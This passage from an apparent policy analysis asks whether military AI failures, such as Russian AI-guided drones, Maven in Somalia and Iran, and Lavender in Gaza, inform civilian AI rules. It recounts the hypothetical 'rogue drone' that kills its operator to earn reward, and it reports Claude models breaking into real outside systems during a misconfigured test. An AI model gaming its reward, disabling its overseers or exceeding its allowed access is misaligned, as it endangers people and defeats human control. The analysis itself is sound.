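Nvidia told the *New York Times* that the Jetson Orin was a consumer-grade product "sold to students, developers and startups", and that it does not sell the module in Russia but resellers widely offer it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that Nvidia said it could not track where each device went afterwards. The Insider also reports that Ukrainian military intelligence announced on 12 August that it had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings dated it to March 2025, well after Western countries had restricted exports to Russia. Nvidia does not seem to have announced any change to the product or its terms of sale.

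Politicians reacted quickly and also focused on the supply of hardware. On 25 August, the day after the *New York Times* published its report, the news agency IANS covered a statement by Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. In *Senator Warren Statement on Reports that NVIDIA's AI Computers Are Powering Moscow's AI Drones*, she questioned whether Nvidia was doing enough to keep its technology from adversaries. She wanted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about how the company monitors where its products go and what buyers use them for. She did not ask why the drone had crashed, a question one would not expect a banking committee to take up.

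Huang appeared before the committee on 3 December. By then the main concern was China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises the questions as being about chips smuggled to China, sales to a company in Singapore, and Huang's relationship with one of that company's former executives.

In August, Shilov noted in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (2026) that US export controls covered the powerful accelerators in data centres but not small computers that run AI models locally. By the end of November, US officials were considering tighter export rules for Jetson processors, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). They had not decided which models to include, if any.

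If the government adopts such a rule, some people will probably describe it as a lesson from Zaporizhzhia. The rule would pass the timing test. It has no trace so far, because EconoTimes does not connect the proposal with the drone deaths, and the difference test would be hard to pass given the cruise missile and the long dispute over chips for China. More fundamentally, an export control keeps hardware away from an adversary but does nothing to make civilian AI safer. Civilian robot makers who lost access to Jetson would have to revise and retest their software, but their robots would be no better at avoiding buildings.

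### The entry in the OECD's monitor

The clearest response from a civilian AI body was another automated entry in the OECD's monitor. The entry, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), classifies the event as an AI incident because the system's role in the deaths was "direct and causal". According to the entry, the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station".

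Both halves of that phrase conflict with the Ukrainian account, in which humans selected the gas station and the drone did not strike it. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, and a short automatic summary will sometimes be wrong. But these errors remove everything an engineer could use. Someone searching the monitor for aircraft that hit obstacles would have no reason to open this entry, and someone counting cases in which AI chose a target and hit it would wrongly include this one.

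AI safety institutes and standards bodies do not appear to have responded publicly to the attack by early December. Five months is a short time for a standards committee, but the lack of an official report to respond to is a more serious difficulty. Ukraine has released its findings mainly through interviews, and Russia has no reason to release any.

### Trials with few published results

Ukrainian officials say the drone that killed three people was one of the autonomous Molniyas that Russia has been testing on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Local commanders told Kramer that the tests had concentrated on pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, along with military recruitment centres, but that they did not know why. Some of the drones exploded on impact and others landed intact.

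Even the Russian developers may know little about how each drone failed, because the drones transmit nothing and the defenders collect the wreckage. In an ordinary trial, engineers record every flight, including the ones where nothing went wrong. Outsiders know even less, since nobody has published how many drones Russia launched in these tests, how many hit the type of object they were meant to find, or how many came close to hitting people. Without these figures, one fatal crash is not enough to judge whether the system is unusually unreliable.

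Ukraine has also tested a fully autonomous system, Mykhailo Fedorov, who was then defence minister or had just left the post, told the *New York Times* in late July. Meduza places the trials in Russian-annexed Crimea. Nobody had reported deaths from them by late August. Ukrainian units also use drones that can finish an attack without a pilot when the enemy jams the signal, according to a summary of *New York Times* reporting on Charter 97, a Belarusian news site. Matviyuk's figure for his own drones is a rare public estimate of how such guidance performs, but it covers only missed targets, not how often the software locked on to the wrong thing.

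The public knows what it does about the Molniya largely because Russia neglected to encrypt the module. If the module had been encrypted, investigators would have found a drone with a camera and a cheap computer, but could not have told whether it used them to select targets or only to navigate. Russian engineers can presumably encrypt the next version.

### The simulation that never took place

One of the most widely repeated stories about an autonomous weapon going wrong involved no weapon. In 2023, comments attributed to Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, spread rapidly online. They described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone got around its training and killed its operator. In the version most people heard, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked the operator because he kept refusing permission to fire.

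The Air Force denied on 2 June that the test had taken place. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, quotes spokesperson Ann Stefanek as saying, "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." Stefanek added that the Air Force had run no such simulations and that the colonel's remarks had probably been taken out of context. No evidence has emerged that the test took place, though an armed force has an obvious interest in denying such a story.

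The rogue drone story provides no feedback, because nobody built the system and so it could not behave in a way its designers had failed to predict. Civilian AI researchers had also been writing for years about the danger it illustrates, that a machine rewarded for reaching a goal may have an incentive to disable anyone who can stop it, so a civilian policy that cited the story would fail the difference test. The influence more likely ran the other way, with an officer applying a problem that civilians had already described to a military setting.

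The drone story spread because it came with a simple explanation. The designers rewarded the wrong thing, and the machine did what they rewarded. Listeners did not need to wait for an inquiry or understand how the drone navigated. The Libyan case spread for a similar reason, helped by the phrase "hunted down", even though the panel had not explained what happened. In Zaporizhzhia, people died and investigators recovered software, but the fatal failure was duller and would take more work to learn from, because an aircraft had simply not cleared a building.

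Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and other factors could also explain why the rogue drone story spread. It appeared a few months after ChatGPT had made AI an everyday topic, and it seemed to come from an Air Force officer with direct knowledge. Even so, people who write civilian rules also read the news, and a story that confirms a fear they already have is easier to remember than an unexplained crash.

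## Targeting software and strikes on civilians in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

With a targeting decision-support system, a person still approves each strike. If a strike kills the wrong people, the software may have proposed a bad target, someone may have given it bad information, or the person approving the strike may have had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake. A civilian engineer would learn something different in each case. The cause is in question for strikes in Somalia, Gaza and Iran, and investigators have not published enough about any of them to determine it.

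### From raw data to an approved target

In May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a House subcommittee how the Maven Smart System began (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). In 2017, intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Project Maven's engineers trained computer vision models to alert analysts when something of interest appeared in the video. According to Stanley, the models worked but did not help enough, because analysts still had to move between eight unconnected screens and many PowerPoint slides. The project then put everything on one shared display, and the platform now has more than 50,000 users.

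The display combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text, among other sources, according to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Albergotti describes users planning a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, in minutes instead of hours or days. Maven can suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions each would need. Staff review the proposal, and a commander decides whether to strike.

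Errors arise differently for moving and fixed targets. A model that spots a truck in live video may have misread the image, or the truck may belong to a farmer. Fixed targets such as buildings usually come from a database. According to Albergotti, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains its own target list, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. If the database is wrong and nobody requests the comparison, the system can propose a school as a target without any model malfunctioning.

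Combining data may even hide such an error. Old and new records look much alike on the same screen unless the designers show how old each one is. A reviewer who sees the same label in two places may also take it for confirmation, even if both came from a single entry.

Armed forces use battle damage assessments to catch mistakes after a strike. Cohen explains in a July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages establish basic facts, such as whether a weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened.

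Stanley's testimony was mostly about speed. He said Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the Iran war and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the statement he described a cut from weeks to hours, probably for a different step in the process. He gave no figure for how often Maven proposed a wrong target, and he did not mention civilian casualties.

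### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tried to find out whether civilians fared better or worse after Maven arrived. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the project's models reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. These were early computer vision models, not the platform the US later used to plan its strikes on Iran. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia from the two years before that month with those from the two years after.

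Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary on a small news site, reports that alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. Civilians were among the reported dead or injured in roughly 1 in 7 strikes before Maven and more than 1 in 5 afterwards.

The Intercept co-published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The title is accurate but implies more than the numbers can support. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for some 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could also be due to chance alone, because 1 in 7 of 64 strikes is only about nine.

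Maven may still have contributed to the toll. Its purpose was to find more targets and speed up strikes, and if it succeeded, more civilians may have died even if no single strike became more dangerous. But any of several other changes at about the same time could have raised the toll without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the administration loosened rules that had required commanders there to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more.

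The counts also depend on which allegations Airwars accepts. The Intercept (2020) explained that the group rates a claim of civilian harm as "fair" if it has two or more credible sources and military action nearby on that date is likely or confirmed. Counting only fair or confirmed cases, Airwars then had a minimum of 71 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. The new analysis has a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, so either it includes weaker allegations or Airwars has revised its data. This matters because the standard may not have been consistent, as data collection changed partway through the Maven period. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019.

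Manson's book gives one reason to suspect the software. The first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. But the engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so it was not new terrain for them. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

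Shabibi's safest conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali data neither support nor refute Palantir's claim. Measuring Maven's effect would require comparing strikes that used it with strikes under the same rules that did not, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

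One strike in Syria shows what such a disclosure can add. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat told the truth, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating it as a threat, which a more accurate detector would not have prevented.

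Outsiders learned of Maven's part in that raid only in 2026, from Manson's book. A civilian rule written in the intervening seven years is unlikely to have drawn on it, unless its drafters had inside knowledge. The US military was more open about its air strikes in Iraq in February 2024. According to Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped identify the targets, the first such public statement about specific strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that one civilian had died. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026), based on a joint investigation with Airwars, names him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The officer's statement covers the strikes as a group, so it does not show whether Maven picked the site where al-Rawi died.

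### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender, the Israeli program that Schaake cited, reportedly selected people instead of places. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in an April 2024 article for *+972*, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender learned the habits of known militants and then scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants too. Belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. At its peak, the program had marked as many as 37,000 people.

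According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and approved it for wide use. From then on, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That estimate assumes the analysts who checked the sample were right. The officers attributed some errors to militants possibly having given old phones to other people, and one said the training examples had included civil defence workers. A 20-second check could reveal that a phone now belonged to a militant's wife, but not that it belonged to his brother.

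The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

Part of this disagreement is about words, because a program that cross-references records can also rank people. The accounts of human review could also both be true, since an army can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Records of how long officers took and how often they rejected a name could show what they did, but the army published none with its reply. The testimony of six insiders is enough to take the allegation seriously but does not establish an error rate. If their account is right, officers formally approved the names Lavender produced without exercising meaningful human control.

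### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, a few yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the military area, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. A playground and sports markings had also appeared years before the attack. Maps had shown the building as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica.

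US targeting records still listed the building as a military facility. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Outdated records were already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some of the military's target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

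The school was hit on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Trump said a week later that Iran had done it. The open-source investigators Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Of the countries at war, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks. By then, according to Cohen's sources, the US military's initial assessment had indicated that US forces were responsible. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

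US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026). Reviewers could have had longer than that for each target, because planners had probably listed many of the sites long before and many people could work at once. But the hurry seems to have mattered. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and did so for "expediency". There is no report that the commanders saw the analyst's separate note about the school.

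US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it ordered vetting.

The Pentagon had meanwhile removed most of the people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. After a US missile killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration created a programme of about 200 staff to reduce civilian harm. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of the programme was gone by March 2026. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did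 not assess the Minab site before the strike. Some of ProPublica's sources had lost their jobs in the cuts, so they had reason to stress the value of their work. Critics had argued that extra oversight could make commanders slower to act.

Those staff would have mapped civilian life around likely targets and updated the no-strike list, which names places such as schools and hospitals that forces must not attack. It is still unknown whether the Minab school was on that list. The programme is also a small example of feedback within the armed forces. A bad strike in Kabul led to new rules, but the next administration largely abandoned them within months.

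### How many people died

The public death tolls come from Iranian authorities, the UN and news organisations, and they differ in both scope and size. One of the highest is in an automated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026).

| Origin of the figure | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
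| Iranian health officials, in ProPublica | More than 165 | Most were under 12 |
| UN fact-finding mission, in EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |
| Separate UN communication of July, in EconoTimes | At least 168 | Not given |
| Newsweek, in O'Connor | 156 | 120 |
| Incident monitor, in OECD | More than 175 | Not given |

Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, while the UN communication gave 168 as a provisional minimum for children and adults together. Someone may have confused the two counts. The mission's figure of 157 is probably the best available, because it comes from a formal inquiry and Newsweek's count is nearly the same.

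### How the account of AI's role changed

AI came under suspicion almost immediately. In the first days of the war, news organisations had reported that Palantir's software was identifying and ranking targets in Iran, and Newswav carried an article on the calls for congressional oversight that followed. By 13 March, the OECD's monitor had listed Maven's recommendations as a contributing factor in the attack on the school. This claim went well beyond the evidence, because the Pentagon had only just begun to investigate.

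Five days later, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, saying that people had left an error in the record and that the software was not at fault. The *Los Angeles Times* report on the analyst's missing note supported the claim about the record but did not settle whether Maven had played a part.

The officer in charge of the inquiry submitted findings to Central Command in April, but they went no further. Cohen reported that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, an omission his sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. One of them said the Pentagon was in "damage control". A US official said instead that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the findings needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That description doesn't fit a simple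 software fault or a single careless analyst.

The leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI against Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among its concerns. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. Nobody appeared for the Pentagon or Palantir, so members could discuss the doubts about human approval that Oliverio reported but could not test them against what happened in Minab.

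Bloomberg published its investigation the following week, based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. According to EconoTimes' summary of those accounts, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command personnel reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much, which would be automation bias. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

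Bloomberg's and Albergotti's sources contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Human analysts could have left a false record in the database, as Albergotti's sources said, and Maven could have turned it into a recommendation that people trusted too much. The sources do disagree on whether AI had any part in handling a fixed target like this one. Bloomberg's seem better placed to know because they had taken part in the inquiry, while many of Albergotti's were former officials reasoning from how the military normally selects targets. But both groups were anonymous, and an official might prefer to blame either software or analysts who left long ago.

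Later statements have added mostly opinion. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, which nobody seriously disputes. That month Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the inquiry's findings until after the 3 November midterm elections. The findings were still secret on 26 November, when O'Connor's analysis appeared.

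Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning. This rule would bind only the armed forces, so it would not be a civilian norm.

### Claude's function inside Maven

Maven includes Anthropic's Claude, but accounts conflict on what the model does. Albergotti wrote that Claude "quickly scans and summarizes relevant documents" and that language models were far from being able to make targeting decisions. According to The Decoder, Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one".

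The Decoder's number is close to the total number of targets that US and Israeli forces struck in the first 24 hours. Its article may therefore have credited Claude with the output of the whole platform, which also contains computer vision models, databases and ranking tools. Another possibility is that staff asked Claude to list candidate targets from intelligence documents, which could be described as either summarising or suggesting targets. Stanley's testimony does not mention Claude.

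It is well established that Claude was part of Maven and processed text, but whether it proposed or ranked targets is disputed. No published account shows that it handled any document about the Minab school, and Bloomberg's finding, as EconoTimes relays it, is about Maven as a whole. What Anthropic or its other customers could learn depends on what Claude did. The fault was in the file if Claude faithfully summarised outdated information, but in the model if Claude left out a warning about the file's age.

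### What could still explain the strike

The published evidence fits several explanations for the Minab school strike, and more than one could be true. The explanation least relevant to AI is that the bad database record was enough to cause the strike, so any staff relying on it would have bombed the school with or without Maven. The history of the site's target file could test this by showing whether planners had chosen the site for the opening strikes before Maven recommended it.

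Maven may instead have moved the site from a long list to a short one. A list compiled over decades presumably contains far more sites than a force can hit in a day, so the software's ranking matters. A log of Maven's recommendations, with the data behind each one, would show why this building came up on the first day and whether the screen displayed the record's age.

Bloomberg's sources point to excessive trust, a claim that needs evidence of what reviewers did. Usage logs might show how long they spent examining the site and whether they opened recent imagery. It would also help to know how often they rejected Maven's other recommendations. A rate near zero would suggest that approval had become a formality, although it could also mean that most of the proposals were sound. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a witness at the September hearing, told O'Connor that operators have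 very little time to review the intelligence on each target.

Cohen's account of the bypassed warnings suggests that commanders knew the data was stale and risked other people's lives anyway, which excessive trust in a machine is not needed to explain. Records of who dismissed the warnings would show whether anyone considered Minab individually or commanders waived the warnings for many targets at once. The no-strike list as it stood on 27 February would help establish how much the staff cuts mattered. If the school was on the list, somebody failed to apply it. If it was not, a fully staffed civilian-harm team might have added it, though earlier reviewers had looked at the same building and missed the change.

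Each explanation would support a different civilian rule. Linking databases and displaying the age of the data would address a bad record, while better training and interfaces would address excessive trust. Neither remedy would have helped if commanders read a warning and overrode it. A standards committee that cited Minab today would have to guess which explanation to base its rule on.

Congress could ask for most of these records. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Larry Lewis, who founded CNA's centre on autonomy and AI, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". The usual check is the third stage of the damage assessment. Unless someone has ordered that stage for Minab since July, there is no record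 of it for Congress to request.

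## Why military findings rarely reach civilian bodies

Secrecy is the best-known obstacle to turning lessons from wartime failures into civilian rules, but there are others. Some failures of targeting software may never get an investigation aimed at preventing a repeat, and civilian bodies often have no legal duty to consider the findings that do become public.

### Which failures get a safety investigation

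The US military runs two separate kinds of investigation after an accident, under the Department of Defense instruction *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019). Safety investigators try to prevent a repeat, while legal investigators gather evidence for lawsuits, claims, discipline and public disclosure. No one may work on both investigations of the same accident.

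An engineer would learn more from the safety investigation. After a serious accident involving a weapon or information system, the office that manages the system must analyse the hazards that contributed to it. The report must also recommend changes to the equipment, especially ones that make human error less likely. A safety investigation of the Minab school strike would have had to consider, for example, whether Maven's display made an old record look current.

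But Minab probably does not qualify. The department investigates "mishaps", which it defines as unplanned events, and under a flowchart in the instruction, an event is not a mishap if someone intended its outcome. US forces chose the building in Minab and hit it. One could argue that nobody meant to kill schoolchildren, and the definition does cover injuries to outsiders. Still, the standard categories are aviation, weapons, space, motor vehicles, ground and ships, and the weapons category covers events like accidental explosions and stray missiles. None fits an attack that went as planned against the wrong target, although the department can add categories.

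The instruction is clearer about friendly fire. It requires both a safety and a legal investigation when US forces mistakenly kill or wound people on their own side in action. "Their own side" includes allied troops, contractors and aid workers who accompany US forces, but not local civilians. The military will therefore investigate how to prevent a repeat if a missile battery shoots down an allied jet, but might not if software helps put a school on a strike list. It has had other ways to study civilian deaths, such as the third stage of the damage assessment and the civilian-harm programme. As of July, nobody had ordered the third-stage assessment for Minab, and the Pentagon had already cut most of the civilian-harm programme.

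Small failures can also go uninvestigated. The department requires a safety investigation if an accident does at least $50,000 of damage, makes someone miss a day of work or causes certain lesser injuries on the job. Each service sets its own procedures for less serious accidents and near misses. Suppose a cheap experimental drone locked on to the wrong vehicle, missed and landed in an empty field. Its designers could learn a lot from that flight, but the department-wide rules would not require an investigation.

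### Findings that outsiders cannot read

When a safety investigation does take place, the public usually cannot read its conclusions because of a rule called safety privilege. This rule is separate from classification, which protects information whose release could damage national security. Privilege also covers unclassified material, including the investigators' findings, causes and recommendations, and anything a witness told them under a promise of confidentiality. The department will not release privileged material under the Freedom of Information Act.

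The US military treats some safety information as privileged for much the same reason that civil aviation investigators avoid assigning blame, which is to get people to talk to them. The military may not use privileged information to discipline anyone or to settle who is liable. Its investigators may promise confidentiality to individual witnesses in accidents involving aircraft, friendly fire or complex systems, but they may not routinely promise it to every witness.

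Civil aviation protects candour while still publishing its conclusions. The NTSB told the public what it thought had caused the Potomac collision, whereas the military's privilege covers investigators' findings about the cause. As a result, an outsider may be able to get an animation made only from a military aircraft's flight-recorder data, once officials have checked it for sensitive content, but not the investigators' explanation of what it shows.

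One way around this, under the instruction, is for a service's safety centre to "sanitise" a report by removing the date, the place, the equipment's identification number, all names and anything else that would identify the accident. The findings and causes are then no longer privileged. This could work well for a routine engine failure. It may not work at all for the famous accidents that outsiders most want explained, because the instruction forbids release if publicity has made an accident recognisable no matter what the editors remove.

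The department may also release findings about accidents more than 30 years old, if this would not harm national defence or the privilege itself. A safety report on a 2026 accident could therefore be released only after 2056, unless the secretary of defense authorises an earlier release.

Congress has very limited access. The chair and the senior opposition member of either armed services committee can personally ask for a briefing and read the relevant parts of a report there. They may not share the contents with the public, other agencies or other members, so a legislator on another committee drafting a civilian AI bill could not learn from them why a military system had failed.

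Information travels slowly even inside the armed forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* describes a new annual training that would let aircraft maintainers receive the full findings, causes and recommendations from accidents if they sign a nondisclosure agreement. Because the training is new, many maintainers had presumably been working without the full explanation.

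Military findings can still be published. Legal investigations exist partly to inform the public, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 led to published reports that civilians could learn from. But an inquiry can also stay secret for reasons unrelated to safety privilege, as with the Pentagon's unreleased findings on Minab.

### What contractors know

Many technology companies sell to both armies and civilians, but these rules limit their ability to pass findings from one to the other. The instruction lets contractors see privileged findings when there is a specific safety reason. The company must first sign an agreement stating which information it needs and why, and must promise to use it only to meet the requirements of its contract. It may share the information only with employees who need to know it, and must return or destroy it afterwards.

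A company might sell similar image-recognition software to the military and to hospitals. If a privileged report explained why the military version had failed, the company could use it to repair that version, but would apparently break its promise by using it to repair the hospital version. Its engineers could hardly forget the report, so some lessons probably cross over anyway, but nobody could safely record their source. The rules may therefore both discourage feedback and hide the feedback that occurs, which matters for the trace test.

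Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) looked at Germany's HENSOLDT and Spain's Indra, which both work on EU-funded defence AI and sell to civilian customers. Neither had explained how it keeps knowledge, data and tools from a military project out of its civilian products. HENSOLDT referred questions about the project to the project's coordinator and the EU authority in charge. Besliu worried that military technology might carry its faults into civilian use. A company could ease that worry by keeping its military work completely separate, but this would also stop it from sharing whatever its engineers had learned about safety.

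Few people have a strong reason to report a failure to civilians. An army that explains why its software picked the wrong target also tells its enemies how to fool the software. A supplier that reports a failure may lose a contract or face a lawsuit. The people harmed have the best reason to complain, but they seldom know that software was involved. The lack of their reports is a serious problem because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An office worker whose chatbot misbehaves can contact the company that runs it, but Barakat, who lost his arm in the 2019 strike near Barisha, had no way to know that Maven had detected the vehicle.

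Companies can publish quickly about their own failures when no military customer is involved. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explained how a misconfigured test had let Claude models break into real outside systems. It judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real.

### The military exemption in the EU's AI Act

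Even if a useful finding gets out, a civilian regulator may have no authority over the system it concerns. The clearest case is Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*. The Act does not apply to AI systems insofar as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and whether a government or a private company is doing the work.

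Two parts of that wording limit the exemption. "Exclusively" means that a system with a second, civilian purpose does not escape the Act. "In so far" attaches the exemption to particular uses, so that the same software can be exempt in one building and regulated in the next. The AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes how this should work for dual-use systems:

- If a provider sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, it must make the system comply with the Act. Armed forces can still use it for military purposes outside the Act.
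- If someone takes a purely military system and uses it for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies. Whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies.
- If an army adopts a civilian product, its military use of the product is exempt.

Claude's use in Maven resembles the last case. European law can regulate the model when a European business uses it, but not when a NATO member uses it to plan strikes, so it cannot require that member to report failures.

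Several of the specialists Besliu interviewed thought the dual-use rules apply too late. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi said that by the time a military system enters the civilian market, regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected data or what they assumed. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX added that developers may have trained the system on data that would not meet civilian standards. Nobody is clearly responsible for tracking a system as it moves from military to civilian use. A European Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the European Defence Fund, which pays for some of this development, supports research and "does not go further than that".

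The exemption may be narrower in practice than it looks. According to a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, other laws still apply, and lawyers will struggle to separate national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not. That could help someone who objects to a police system, but it would do little to help an engineer find out why a missile hit a school.

The EU can revise the AI Act quickly in response to visible civilian harm. Less than two years after the Act came into force in August 2024, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Its preamble cites the widespread use of such systems since the Act was adopted. Civilian harm seems to have fed back into the law in a way that battlefield incidents have not. The victims lived under EU law, the harm was public, and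 no exemption kept legislators from acting on it.

### Whether reporting laws could reach a battlefield

New laws require some AI companies to report serious failures to the government. If one of these laws covered a wartime failure, a civilian agency would learn of it without waiting for a journalist to report it.

The EU's AI Act does not require companies to report military incidents, because Article 2(3) excludes military use. For other uses, the European Commission's *Article 73*, an official online copy current to July 2026, requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system on the EU market to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it happened. The company must then investigate and correct the fault, and before telling the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. An engineer would want something close to this after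 a bad strike. But even without the military exclusion, no national authority would receive reports of incidents in Iran, Gaza, Somalia or Ukraine, because none of them is an EU member state.

California's SB 53 comes closer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, contains no general military exemption. The law covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", and two of the listed types could in principle happen in war.

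One is harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk. A strike would qualify if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people and a model materially contributed by acting "with no meaningful human oversight" in a way that would be a crime such as murder if a person did it. Minab passes the threshold for deaths, but it is doubtful that it meets the other conditions. Nothing published connects Claude to the school, and people approved the target. If staff were approving Maven's recommendations without really examining them, the oversight was arguably not meaningful, but a developer would have little reason to make that argument against itself.

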